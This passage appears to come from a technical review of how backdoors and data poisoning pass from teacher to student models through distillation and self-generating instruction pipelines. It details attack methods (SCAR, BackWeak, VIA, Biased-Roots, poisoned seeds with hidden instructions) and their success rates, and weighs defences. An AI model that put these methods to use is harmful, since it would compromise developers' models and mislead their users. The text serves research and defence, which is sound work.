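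The developer's training settings also made a large difference, and the attack can succeed more often than the main results show. Raising the Alpaca student's learning rate by a factor of 2.5 increased the share of harmful answers when the trigger was present from 23.9% to 59.6%, but cut the student's MMLU score from 60% to 51%. When the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, at a high learning rate, the trigger worked 48.2% of the time and the MMLU score stayed at 58%.

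### Lost safety training is not a backdoor

De Muri and colleagues repeated the Alpaca experiment with three other teacher–student pairs. In the jailbreak tests, every teacher gave harmful answers to at least 96% of requests with the trigger and at most 4.3% of those without it, but the students' results varied far more.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, no trigger | Harmful, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
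|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

The attack had its highest success rate on the Qwen student, but a routine safety test without the trigger would probably have stopped that student's release. The Llama 2 student is more worrying because it looks fairly safe in normal use, but the trigger makes it five times as likely to give a harmful answer.

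The Mistral student's harmful answers suggest weak safety behaviour rather than a backdoor. But another Mistral student, distilled from the Llama 2 teacher with the French backdoor, answered 68.6% of triggered prompts in French, so backdoors can evidently pass between models from different companies.

Distillation on ordinary instructions can weaken a student's safety training even when the teacher is clean. In the Llama 3 experiments, students of a clean teacher gave harmful answers to about 10% of dangerous requests, or 20% if they had trained on mathematics. De Muri and colleagues blame the backdoored teacher for the Qwen student's poor safety, but their published results include no Qwen student of a clean teacher for comparison. A payload such as answering in French avoids this confusion, because ordinary distillation doesn't cause that behaviour.

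The first version of the T-MTB paper doesn't test how specific the trigger is for either payload. Inserting three words at random into a sentence makes it ungrammatical, and a student might respond to other misplaced words as well. Control strings like those Sumit and colleagues used would settle whether it does.

### A backdoor that sleeps in the teacher

A T-MTB teacher responds to its own trigger, so a thorough inspection could in principle find the backdoor. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SCAR, an attack on image classifiers that removes this opportunity. The teacher classifies triggered images correctly, but the students distilled from it misclassify them.

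SCAR solves one optimisation problem inside another. Let T be the teacher, with weights θ, and S a stand-in student, with weights ω. An image x has the correct class y, G(x) is the same image with the trigger added, and t is the class the attacker wants. CE is the cross-entropy loss for the class named in the formula. The inner problem is ordinary distillation on clean images:

ω\*(θ) = the ω that minimises the average of CE(S(x), y) + δ · KL(T(x), S(x))

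The outer problem adjusts the teacher, and S\* is the student that results from the inner problem:

minimise over θ the average of CE(T(x), y) + α · CE(T(G(x)), y) + β · CE(S\*(x), y) + γ · CE(S\*(G(x)), t)

The first two terms keep the teacher correct on both clean and triggered images. The term weighted by β keeps the student accurate on clean images, and the term weighted by γ trains the student to assign triggered images to class t. In the main experiments, all the weights are 1.

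The difficulty is that the teacher's weights affect the student only through a whole round of training. Chen and colleagues estimate that indirect effect with a method called implicit differentiation:

gradient for θ = g(θ) − H(ωθ)ᵀ · H(ωω)⁻¹ · g(ω)

Here g(θ) is the direct effect of the teacher's weights on the outer loss, and g(ω) is the effect of the student's weights. The two H matrices contain second derivatives of the inner loss. Together they estimate how the finished student's weights would move if the teacher's changed slightly. Inverting H(ωω) exactly would take too much computation for a whole network, so the researchers approximate the result in 100 steps. Preparing one teacher still took about 21 hours on a single graphics card for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and 59 hours for a 50-class subset of ImageNet.

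On CIFAR-10, the main teacher put only 1.5% of triggered images in the attacker's class, while its students put 77% to 99.9% there, depending on their architecture and the type of distillation. On the ImageNet subset, the teacher's rate was 2.1% and the students' ranged from 53% to 92%. The attack also worked, though less reliably, when the students trained on images from a different source, where their rates were 55% to 76%.

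Chen and colleagues ran seven backdoor detectors on SCAR teachers and report that all of them failed, which is an overstatement for some of them. Neural Cleanse, which looks for unusually small changes that push images into one class, flagged one of three teachers as backdoored but named the wrong target classes. Another detector did the same for two of the three. A model-sharing site that applied the detectors' own thresholds would still have rejected those teachers, although it might also reject clean models on equally weak evidence.

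Even a perfect test of the teacher's behaviour would miss the attack, because the teacher classifies triggered images correctly. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to inspect the finished student even if the teacher looks safe. This is good advice for any kind of distillation, although SCAR has been shown only on image classifiers, and its nested training would take far more computation on a language model.

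### Is it a backdoor at all?

SCAR depends on a prepared trigger. Before training the malicious teacher, the attacker searches for a pattern that already pushes a clean teacher and its clean student towards the chosen class. The attack worked on only 1% to 2% of triggered images when Chen and colleagues used a plain white patch instead. When they kept the prepared trigger but left out the stand-in student, the attack still worked 80% to 84% of the time in one type of student and 5% to 54% in another.

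The students may therefore have no backdoor, and the trigger may be an adversarial pattern that would fool most image classifiers. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) tested this with a simplified version of SCAR without a stand-in student. They prepared triggers of four strengths, trained a teacher to ignore each one, and distilled students from it. They also measured how much each trigger increased a clean teacher's predictions of the attacker's class.

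| Largest change to a pixel | Increase in a clean teacher | Attack success in students |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14 points | 4–5% |
| 16/255 | 70 points | 30–34% |
| 24/255 | 88 points | 61–69% |
| 32/255 | 90 points | 84–88% |

The attack succeeded only with triggers that already fooled a clean model. One interpretation is that the attacker makes the teacher unusually resistant to an adversarial pattern, and the student does not inherit that resistance. Chen and colleagues compare their trigger to such a pattern. But they also report an attack success rate of 0% for clean models, which is hard to reconcile with a trigger that they optimised to fool clean models.

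Wang and Zhao did not test the full version of SCAR, whose stand-in student raised attack success from 31% to 86% in one type of student. They make a stronger case against ADBA, which they rebuilt from its published description. On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger alone worked on 85% to 97% of images in models without a backdoor.

If a trigger also fools students of clean teachers, a developer can't solve the problem by finding a more trustworthy teacher. To find out whether it does, researchers need to test the trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher, which studies of the older image attacks often didn't do.

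### Slow training and fragile backdoors

Wang and Zhao then showed with their attack, BackWeak, that an attacker can pass on a real backdoor without a powerful trigger or a simulated student. BackWeak starts with a clean teacher and a faint pattern that has almost no effect on it. The attacker fine-tunes the teacher to respond to the pattern, using a learning rate 100 times lower than in the original training. On CIFAR-10, the pattern worked on less than 5% of images in clean students. After the attack, it worked on 89% to 99.9% of images in eight of nine student set-ups and on 61% in the ninth. Even a white patch, which had failed with SCAR, worked on 75% to 91% of images.

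The low learning rate was essential. At the original rate, the teacher learned the backdoor perfectly, but only 3.6% of triggered images fooled its student. That figure rose to 34% at a tenth of the rate and 97% at a hundredth. Wang and Zhao suggest that fast training lets the teacher treat triggered images as a separate case, without changing its other outputs. Slow training would blend the backdoor into features that the teacher uses for every image, so that its outputs on clean images also carry traces of the backdoor. If so, BackWeak and T-MTB both work by making the backdoor less separate from the teacher's normal behaviour, so that a student can pick it up by copying that behaviour.

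An attacker who publishes a model cannot control the developer's training settings, and these can still ruin the attack. BackWeak succeeded on 96% of triggered images at a temperature of 3, but on only 21% at a temperature of 1, which gives the teacher's small probabilities little weight. It succeeded on 19% when the student learned mostly from the correct labels and gave the teacher's outputs a weight of only 0.1.

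Wang and Zhao conclude that the transfer of backdoors through distillation is "fundamentally delicate", and that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's data or settings would struggle to overcome active cleaning. In their tests, one standard cleaning method reduced the attack's success on students to about the level seen in clean models. Not knowing the victim's data was much less of an obstacle by itself. The attacker and victim shared no training images, and the backdoor remained highly effective when the victim switched to a dataset with a noticeably different mix of images.

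## Poison that appears in answers to ordinary questions

A hidden trigger is useless to an attacker if it appears in none of the prompts from which the teacher generates training data. The attacker can instead poison the teacher so that the payload appears in its answers to queries that don't contain a trigger. The payload is then in the student's training text, and the student can learn it without access to the teacher's probabilities.

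In the earlier example of a 52,000-prompt dataset, a perfect backdoor yielded at most about 125 payload examples, while a teacher that writes the payload in 57% of all its answers would yield almost 30,000.

### Planting a payload inside useful answers

Ordinary poisoning adds whole examples to the teacher's data, such as a question about a politician paired with a slanted answer. The teacher then gives slanted answers only when that politician comes up. In the Virus Infection Attack (VIA), Liang and colleagues insert the poisoned text into good answers to unrelated questions, so that an insult to the politician might appear halfway through a travel itinerary. The teacher learns to include the poisoned text in answers of any kind.

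An attacker can spread a backdoor in the same way. VIA rewrites the poisoned example as a plain statement that a certain question containing the trigger should get a certain answer, and inserts that statement. The trigger and the payload then pass to the student together as text, even if no prompt contains the trigger.

Some positions in an answer work better than others. Let A be the question and the answer so far, W the payload with its wrapping, and R the rest of the answer. Liang and colleagues look for positions and wrappings that make this product large:

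[1 / P(R | A)] · P̃(W | A) · P̃(R | A, W)

P is the probability under a clean model and P̃ is the probability under the poisoned one. The first factor is large where the answer could continue in many ways, so no single normal continuation competes strongly with the payload. The second is larger when the wrapping fits the text before it, and the third is larger when the rest of the answer still makes sense after the wrapping.

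Choosing position and wrapping together would take too much computation, so VIA picks the position first. It scores each short phrase c in the dataset:

score(c) = log N(c) − log M(c)

N(c) is the number of times the phrase occurs, and M(c) is the number of times its most common continuation follows it. A phrase that occurs 10,000 times and is followed by its most common continuation 50 times scores log 200, or about 5.3. A phrase that always continues the same way scores 0. A high-scoring phrase works much like a trigger, except that it appears in the teacher's own answers.

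The attacker can wrap the payload in quotation marks, or have a language model write text that joins it to its surroundings. The attacker can also hide the payload in answers on related subjects, such as a political payload in answers about leadership.

Liang and colleagues tested VIA on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 teachers, with the same 2% of poison as in their tests of ordinary attacks. Each teacher trained on only 4,000 or 5,000 examples, so 80 to 100 of them contained a payload. The table shows infection rates for three payloads without triggers: a slanted opinion of Donald Trump, a false value for the mathematical constant e, and a recommendation of OpenAI. (The paper introduces the first attack as praise for Trump, but the planted sentences are hostile.)

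| Where the payload goes | Trump | Value of e | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question-and-answer examples | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Start of unrelated answers | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| End of unrelated answers | 78.0% | 0.2% | 73.4% |
| Random position | 65.1% | 40.4% | 66.7% |
| After a chosen three-word phrase | 72.4% | 28.7% | 66.1% |
| After a chosen four-word phrase | 85.6% | 62.4% | 87.8% |
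| Three-word phrase, related answers, quotation marks | 57.9% | 57.5% | 58.9% |
| Three-word phrase, related answers, linking text | 23.0% | 14.5% | 58.0% |

Searching for good phrases helped, but an attacker could succeed without it. Placing payloads at random positions worked about as well as using three-word phrases, and worked better for the false value of e. Payloads at the start of answers hardly spread.

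A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would add the payload to about 2% of its answers. Placing the payload at the start of answers gave roughly that rate, but placing it at a random position gave a surprisingly high 40% to 67%. The theory behind VIA ranks positions but doesn't explain the size of this jump.

The linking text reduced the spread of two payloads, and it sometimes contradicted or softened a payload. In published samples, one teacher gave the false value of e and then added that the number was really π. Another followed the insult to Trump with a call to respect different viewpoints. Both answers count as infected because they contain the payload, but it is unclear what a student would learn from them.

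### Infected data and successful attacks

Spreading a backdoor through clean answers usually made it less reliable in the teacher. Liang and colleagues combined VIA with five existing backdoors. They also tried a mixed version, in which they used VIA to hide half of the poisoned examples in normal answers and kept the other half as ordinary backdoor examples. The table gives averages over the five backdoors.

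| Payload | Measure | Ordinary backdoor | VIA | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Teacher's attack success | 86% | 89% | 83% |
| | Infection rate | 0.04% | 54% | 44% |
| Negative opinions | Teacher's attack success | 84% | 48% | 94% |
| | Infection rate | 0.2% | 60% | 64% |
| Refusals | Teacher's attack success | 90% | 46% | 93% |
| | Infection rate | 0.1% | 54% | 61% |

Some backdoors lost much more of their effectiveness with VIA than the average. One that had produced negative opinions on every triggered prompt did so on only 18.5% of them with VIA. Backdoors meant to produce harmful answers still had high success rates, but the results don't include the rate of harmful answers without the trigger, and some models comply with most dangerous requests anyway. The mixed version restored the teacher's response to the trigger and still put poison in 25% to 79% of the generated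 answers.

VIA sometimes strengthened the attack when the payload had no trigger. Ordinary poisoning made the teacher recommend OpenAI on at most 5% of test prompts, while most versions of VIA made it do so on 63% to 95%. These figures are rough because the test sets seem to have been very small. Every published success rate is a multiple of 1/41 for the Trump payload and of 1/19 for the other two. With 19 prompts, a single answer changes the rate by about 5 points.

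Students might not learn the payload even when the infection rate is high. To test whether they do, Liang and colleagues trained a chain of models over five generations, each on answers from the one before. Attack success dropped sharply after the first generation with ordinary poisoning, but held steady or rose with VIA. The researchers conclude that VIA leaves students about as compromised as their teachers.

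This evidence is much more limited than the infection rates. It consists of curves in an appendix, without a breakdown of student success for every payload and backdoor. The curves also don't show whether a student produces the attacker's text only when the trigger appears or simply repeats it in ordinary answers. Liang and colleagues warn that the mixed version may not have a high success rate in students, even though it does in teachers.

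They also tested a defence based on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a piece of text. An out-of-place sentence often makes it spike. Their detector averages perplexity over a few tokens at a time and flags any example where the average jumps too far. With a three-token window, it caught 87% of payloads inserted at random positions, 46% of those inserted after a chosen phrase, and 29% of those that also had linking text. It wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples.

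That test used equal numbers of clean and poisoned examples, which makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. In a dataset of 5,000 examples, with 2% poisoned using the best-hidden payloads, it would flag about 670 clean examples and only 29 of the 100 poisoned ones.

However, the detector searched the teacher's training data, and the student's developer has an easier job. Each payload without a trigger came in only three wordings. If more than half of the answers in a dataset contain one of the same three sentences, counting repeated sentences should find them. To avoid detection this way, an attacker would have to vary the wording and fit it to each answer.

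### Twenty-five poisoned summaries

Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned answers to ordinary questions in an attack called Biased-Roots. Their main poisoned answers do the task properly but also include an advertisement for a made-up company, with a product and wording that suit the question. One language model writes each answer, a second rates how biased it seems and explains why, and the first then revises it. After ten rounds, the average bias score was 1.6 out of 10, compared with 2.8 for answers written in a single attempt.

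The researchers trained the teacher, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The teacher then answered 5,000 prompts from ten different tasks, and the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter student on those answers. The attackers are the dishonest contractors described earlier, who also have sample prompts from the student's tasks.

In the targeted attack, the researchers added 25 poisoned summaries of product reviews, or 0.25% of the teacher's data. Over three runs, the teacher advertised in an average of 69.4% of its product-review summaries and the student in 76.9%. Neither model advertised in any other task, including summarising film reviews and articles. For the untargeted attack, the researchers spread 50 poisoned answers across the student's tasks. The student then advertised in 73.6% of its answers on those tasks and the teacher in 69.2%. On 50 tasks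 that neither model had trained on, the student advertised in 33.4% of its answers and the teacher in 5.6%.

Only 25 in 10,000 of the teacher's fine-tuning examples were product-review summaries, but every one of them contained an advertisement because the researchers kept the two models' tasks separate. The attack would probably be weaker if the data also included hundreds of clean summaries. The attacker also has to know which tasks a developer will later choose for distillation, which a contractor would be unlikely to know.

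### Why students can be worse than their teachers

Chaudhari and colleagues report that untargeted bias is 6 to 29 times as frequent in the student as in the teacher on unseen tasks. These ratios depend heavily on how rarely advertising appeared in the teacher's answers.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, unseen tasks | Student, unseen tasks | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B | 5.6% | 33.4% | 6 | 28 points |
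| Gemma 2 9B to Qwen2 7B | 4.4% | 44.8% | 10 | 40 points |
| Qwen2 14B to Qwen2 7B | 1.6% | 38.0% | 24 | 36 points |
| Qwen2 14B to Gemma 2 2B | 1.6% | 46.8% | 29 | 45 points |

The teacher's rate of 1.6% represents eight answers out of 500 test prompts. From sampling error alone, its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 3.1%, so the highest ratio could be anywhere from 15 to 58. The differences in percentage points are a better guide, and they are large in all four pairs.

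On the task the attacker targeted, the increase was much smaller. The 7.5-point gap in the main experiment is no larger than the variation between runs, which was about 10 points for the teacher and 7 for the student. But the student also had the higher rate in the other model pairs and with other payloads, which suggests the effect is real. For example, a phishing link appeared in 82.8% of the teacher's summaries and 92.2% of the student's.

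The spread to unseen tasks may simply come from the student's training data. In the untargeted attack, only 0.5% of the teacher's examples contained an advertisement, and it learned from normal answers in 20 tasks not to advertise elsewhere. About 69% of the student's examples contained one, some 3,500 answers across all ten of its tasks, so the student could not learn from them that advertisements belong only in certain tasks. In the targeted attack, nine of the student's ten tasks were clean and it advertised only in the tenth, which fits this explanation. Training a student on equally poisoned data without a teacher would test this directly, but the researchers did not do so.

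Other poisoning experiments give this explanation mixed support. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on twice as many of each, so the share of poison mattered rather than the number of poisoned examples. In one case in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a smaller share worked better. Researchers trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt mentioned the name Michael. The model never did so when trained on those examples alone, but it did 72% of the time after researchers added 100,000 clean examples.

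In the main tests, the student always wrote the most probable continuation, which may explain the smaller increase on the targeted task. Suppose 69% of the summaries in the student's data contain an advertisement and the student can't predict which reviews lead to one. It will learn to give an advertisement a probability of about 69% for every review. If it then always writes the most probable continuation, every summary will contain an advertisement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes exaggerated social biases in students to generated text over-representing the majority patterns in a model's training data.

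If this is right, the student's lead should shrink when both models sample words at random according to their probabilities. In one test, the student led by 10 to 12 points with methods that look for the most probable text and by 5 to 8 points with random sampling. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to confirm the explanation.

Small models may also be worse at keeping a behaviour within its proper limits. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), researchers distilled models that had been trained to be less biased, and the smaller students were often more biased than their teachers, mainly on unfamiliar data. Size can't be the main cause in Biased-Roots, though, because the 7-billion-parameter student of the 9-billion-parameter teacher also spread the advertisements widely. Earlier training made some difference, as Gemma students without prior instruction training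 advertised in 50.6% of answers on unseen tasks, compared with 36.6% for those with it.

Distillation doesn't amplify every bias. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), training on text from an ordinary teacher consistently reduced harmful stereotypes in the student.

Some distillation methods strengthen a backdoor through a feedback loop. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) studies models that process both images and text, with students that write their own answers while the teacher supplies the target probabilities. Once a student starts refusing after a trigger, it writes more refusals, and the teacher's probabilities train it to continue them. This loop can't explain Biased-Roots, because the students there never trained on their own answers.

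Auditors can also use amplification to find hidden biases. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) gave 3-billion-parameter models a preference for owls or for the drink Fanta that appeared only when a question touched on the subject. They then distilled each suspect model's logits on 5,000 unrelated prompts into a copy of the original model with an add-on of only a few million trainable parameters. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the suspect and the original. According to the researchers, it keeps the strongest consistent difference, the preference, and loses many smaller ones that had masked it.

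An automated auditor that did not know what to look for found the Fanta preference in all 30 sessions, up from 33% before distillation, and the owl preference in 70%, up from 37%. When Talaei and colleagues distilled into a full-sized model instead, the auditor found the Fanta preference in only 47% of sessions and the owl preference in 17%. Biased-Roots worked even when training updated all of the student's weights, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain it.

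### Logits add little when the payload is already in the text

For backdoors with rare triggers, the choice between text and logits could decide whether anything transferred. It mattered far less in Biased-Roots, because a student that reads thousands of advertisements has little more to learn from the teacher's probabilities. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave students the teacher's 128 most probable tokens at each position, advertising rose by 4.2 points on the targeted task. In the untargeted attack, it rose from 70.4% to 72.2% on the student's own tasks but fell from 36.6% to 32.8% on unseen ones. The researchers conclude that logits probably transfer the bias better, but all three changes are small enough to be run-to-run variation, and one is a decrease.

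### What filters can see

Chaudhari and colleagues tried several filters to catch the poisoned examples before they reached the teacher, but none worked. Tools that measure toxicity and hurtful language found almost no difference between poisoned and clean answers, as expected, since a polite advertisement contains neither. An AI judge that looked for any kind of bias gave poisoned and clean answers the same low scores. It came from the same model family as the judge that had helped refine the poisoned answers, so it may have missed the same kinds of bias.

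The perplexity test has a similar weakness. The poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would keep them. But the researchers measured perplexity with the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that had written the poison, and a model tends to assign low perplexity to its own writing. A different model might have given the poisoned answers a higher score. A filter could also flag text with unusually low perplexity.

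The researchers did not run these filters on the teacher's answers, where the poison is much easier to see. In the targeted attack, about 350 of the 500 review summaries in the student's data would name the same unknown company. A developer who listed the brand names in those summaries, or compared the summaries with another model's answers to the same prompts, would notice the company at once.

A payload without fixed wording is harder to catch with a word count. Chaudhari and colleagues also trained a teacher to set children's poems in the United States, whatever their titles. It did so in 76% of poems and its student in 89%, compared with less than 1% for clean models. Another teacher suggested meat dishes in 46.8% of its food review summaries, and its student did so in 72.4%. No single example looks suspicious, and a word count would have to cover many place names or dishes. A reader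 can still find the pattern by comparing a few dozen answers to the same task.

The researchers suggest catching such patterns earlier by writing rules for each task and having an AI judge check every example against them. A rule for review summaries might forbid recommending other products. The developer only needs to define what a normal answer should contain, without guessing the attacker's aim. This works best for narrow tasks. A similar rule would be hard to write for open-ended conversation, where recommendations and opinions are often appropriate.

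An attacker therefore has to choose between hiding the poison and spreading it to students. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a conventional backdoor produced its payload on 0.0% of clean prompts in one set of tests on fully trained models. A teacher with such a backdoor would pass ordinary inspection, but the clean data it generated for a student would not contain the payload. VIA and untargeted Biased-Roots reach the student because the payload appears in the teacher's ordinary answers, where it can also be noticed. Targeted Biased-Roots is a compromise, since the teacher behaves normally on other tasks, but a developer who distils the targeted task receives hundreds of examples of the payload. An attacker can avoid this trade-off only if the poison works without a visible payload, as in the attack that *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes.

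## Poisoned seed examples in pipelines that generate their own instructions

Many developers show a model a few seed tasks and have it write more, along with the answers. An attacker who plants a poisoned seed task doesn't need to tamper with the model, but the attack works only if the model copies the planted feature into what it writes.

### How Self-Instruct works

The best-known pipeline of this kind comes from Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, who wrote 175 seed tasks by hand and used GPT-3 to expand them into 52,445 instructions. The pipeline repeats five steps:

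1. It draws eight instructions from a pool, six written by people and two that GPT-3 wrote earlier. The prompt lists these instructions without their answers.
2. GPT-3 continues the list with up to seven new instructions.
3. In separate requests, GPT-3 writes an answer to each new instruction, and an input where the task needs one. These prompts show a fixed set of seed tasks, this time with answers.
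4. Filters discard instructions that are too long, too short or too similar to an existing one, and those with words such as "image" that suggest a task GPT-3 can't do.
5. The remaining instructions join the pool, so step 1 can draw them later.

The similarity filter uses a measure called ROUGE-L. If two texts have m and n words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has L words, then:

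ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

A new instruction must have a similarity score below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool. Generated instructions average about 16 words, and two of that length can share 11 words and still pass.

A payload in a seed's instruction can spread through the loop, because new instructions modelled on it return to the pool. A payload in the answer can't spread that way, since step 1 never shows answers, but if the seed belongs to the fixed set in step 3, the payload appears in GPT-3's prompt whenever it answers a task of that type. The larger of the two types covered 40,861 instructions, so a model that copied the payload 2% of the time would put it in about 800 answers. A backdoor is harder to spread, because it needs a trigger in the instruction and a matching payload in the answer, and Self-Instruct generates instructions and answers in separate requests.

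### Other pipelines and their entry points

Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) reused the 175 seeds with a stronger OpenAI model to generate the 52,000 examples used in many of the experiments above. Its script, tatsu-lab's *generate instruction*, gives the model three seeds with their answers and asks for new examples that also include answers, so a trigger and its payload can be copied together. The script takes its prompt examples only from the human-written seeds, so examples generated from a poisoned seed never appear in later prompts. Each seed appears in 3 of every 175 requests, or 1.7%, which would produce about 890 of the 52,000 examples. If a tenth of those copied the payload, the dataset would contain about 89 poisoned examples.

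*REFINE-AF* (2025), a later pipeline, starts from the same 175 seeds, so a bad seed in a popular public set could enter several datasets. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) replaces some of its seeds with generated instructions that it selects using training logs, so an instruction generated from a bad seed could become a seed too.

Evol-Instruct, the method behind the WizardLM models, rewrites each instruction over several rounds to make it harder or more varied. The payload has to survive every rewrite. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would remain in 41% of cases after four rounds.

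Other methods start from a large body of collected text. OSS-Instruct shows the model a fragment of public code and asks for a programming problem inspired by it. Persona-based generation adds a description of an imagined person to each prompt, and developers can derive millions of these from web pages. One poisoned fragment or persona influences very few examples, so an attacker needs many. But publishing text that a developer may collect is much easier than getting a poisoned task into a list of 175 hand-written ones.

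In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), a model writes an instruction for each passage of web text, and the passage becomes the training answer. A payload in the passage therefore enters the dataset word for word if it passes the filters, and no model has to copy it.

A single document can also seed a whole dataset. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to help write a description of a fictional world. Their pipeline extracted key facts from it, listed types of document that might mention each fact, and generated about 56,000 documents containing 200 million tokens. The researchers repeated the facts to teach them to a model. If an attacker had added a false statement to the description and the pipeline had extracted it as a key fact, thousands of documents might have repeated it.

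### A calculation of how far one bad seed spreads

The following model of Self-Instruct is a calculation, not an experimental finding. It assumes one bad seed among the 175, with the payload in its instruction, and uses three quantities:

- c is the copying rate, the chance that a new instruction contains the payload when one of the eight examples does.
- s is the relative pass rate, the share of infected instructions that pass the filters divided by the share of clean ones that do.
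- x is the share of the machine-written instructions in the pool that already contain the payload.

A prompt contains six human seeds, so it includes the bad one with a probability of 6/175, or 3.4%. It also contains an average of 2x infected machine-written instructions. While infection is rare, the infected share of newly accepted instructions is approximately:

s · c · (6/175 + 2x)

Let R = 2 · s · c. If 1% of the machine-written pool is infected, those instructions by themselves cause about R% of the next batch to be infected. When R is below 1, the infected share settles at:

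s · c · (6/175) / (1 − R)

| Copying rate | Relative pass rate | R | Infected share in the long run | Infected instructions out of 52,445 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.07% | 37 |
| 12.5% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.57% | 300 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.73% | 385 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 2.6% | 1,350 |
| 60% | 1 | 1.2 | Keeps growing | – |

The second row describes a model that imitates each of its eight examples equally often. The infected share then equals the bad seed's share of the original list, 1 in 175.

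Now suppose the developer finds and removes the bad seed when the pool contains 1,000 machine-written instructions, ten of them infected. By the time the pool reaches 52,000, the infected share is multiplied by 52 to the power R − 1. With R at 0.25, it falls from 1% to 0.05%. With R at 1, it stays at 1%, and with R at 1.2, it rises to 2.2%. Even with R at 0.25, the number of infected instructions grows from 10 to 27. That could matter if an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, as *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues.

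The six places reserved for human-written seeds are an important safeguard, although Wang and colleagues mixed human-written and model-generated examples to promote diversity. If all eight examples came from the model's earlier output, R would be 8 · s · c, and an infection could continue indefinitely even if the model imitated each example equally. Any filter that slightly favoured the payload would then make it spread.

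The real copying rate is unknown and probably varies with the payload. It may also fall from one generation to the next as the model paraphrases the payload until it no longer works.

### Experiments with planted examples

Few studies have tested poisoned seeds directly. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) attacked a pipeline that trains a classifier to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. When a new jailbreak appears, a language model writes variants of it, and the classifier trains on those. The researchers hid instructions in some of the original jailbreaks so that the language model would write examples the attacker wanted instead of variants.

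The researchers planted 18 poisoned jailbreaks, and examples generated from them made up at most 1% of the 6,000 training examples. Depending on the attacker's aim, the resulting classifier wrongly flagged every harmless multiple-choice question in a test set, or 98% of questions about professional law. The unpoisoned classifier flagged almost none. In another version of the attack, the classifier missed up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a chosen concept.

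These results show that a few poisoned seeds can do serious damage, but the seeds contained hidden instructions for the generating model rather than relying on it to imitate them. Huang and colleagues report that the attack was less successful without those instructions. They warn that a single input can become hundreds of poisoned examples, but in these experiments each one produced only about three. The pipeline had no loop, and the student was a classifier rather than a model that writes text.

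Defences against hidden instructions worked fairly well. An AI model that screened the seeds missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Replacing the generator with one trained to ignore such instructions cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to 0%. The attack used fixed templates, though, and Huang and colleagues expect an attacker who adapted to these defences to do better.

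The closest evidence on loops comes from *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding agents that keep a library of small programs. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match the task, writes a new program using them as examples, and saves the result. The researchers added eight malicious programs to a library of 232 harmless ones and gave six models 153 tasks.

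At least one malicious program was among the five examples in 78.4% of tasks. In those tasks, the models copied its malicious structure between 25.9% and 53.3% of the time, adding a new malicious program to the library in 20.3% to 41.8% of all tasks. These copying rates are far above the 12.5% expected if every program were imitated equally, but the malicious programs contained features meant to encourage copying, including a comment with an instruction to copy a block exactly. Without those features, the share of tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added a malicious program fell from 41.8% to 11.1%. Some of that 11.1% may be false matches, because the same model's measured rate was 60% on one group of 15 tasks even when the planted programs contained nothing malicious.

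Wu and colleagues then ran the loop for five rounds, replacing half of the library with newly written programs each round. They removed the original malicious programs after the first round. Malicious programs stopped appearing at once with DeepSeek and MiniMax, slowly became less common with GPT-OSS, stayed about as common with Devstral and became slightly more common with Gemma. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced a malicious program rose to 68%.

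DeepSeek had copied the most in the single-round test, so copying alone did not decide the outcome. Its new programs were so specific to their tasks that the agent never retrieved the infected ones again. Qwen3 wrote general-purpose programs that matched many later tasks. Self-Instruct picks examples at random, so an infected instruction is as likely to reappear as any other, however specific it is.

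DeepSeek's infection rate also depended on how much of the library changed each round. While the original malicious programs remained in place, the rate did not grow when a quarter of the library changed, and it levelled off at about 53% when half changed. When three-quarters changed, it had reached 60.1% after five rounds and was still rising. These results support the general prediction that a loop becomes more dangerous as it uses more of its own output, but they come from one model and a short run.

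Research on prompts gives mixed evidence on how strongly poisoned examples influence a model. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attacks that control a model's answers by planting triggers in the prompt's examples, without any training. But in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), poisoning some of the eight examples in a prompt made an attack weaker. That prompt already contained an explicit instruction to respond to the trigger, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of examples alone. Both papers cover how a model answers the current question, whereas a seed attack works only if the model writes new examples that contain the payload.

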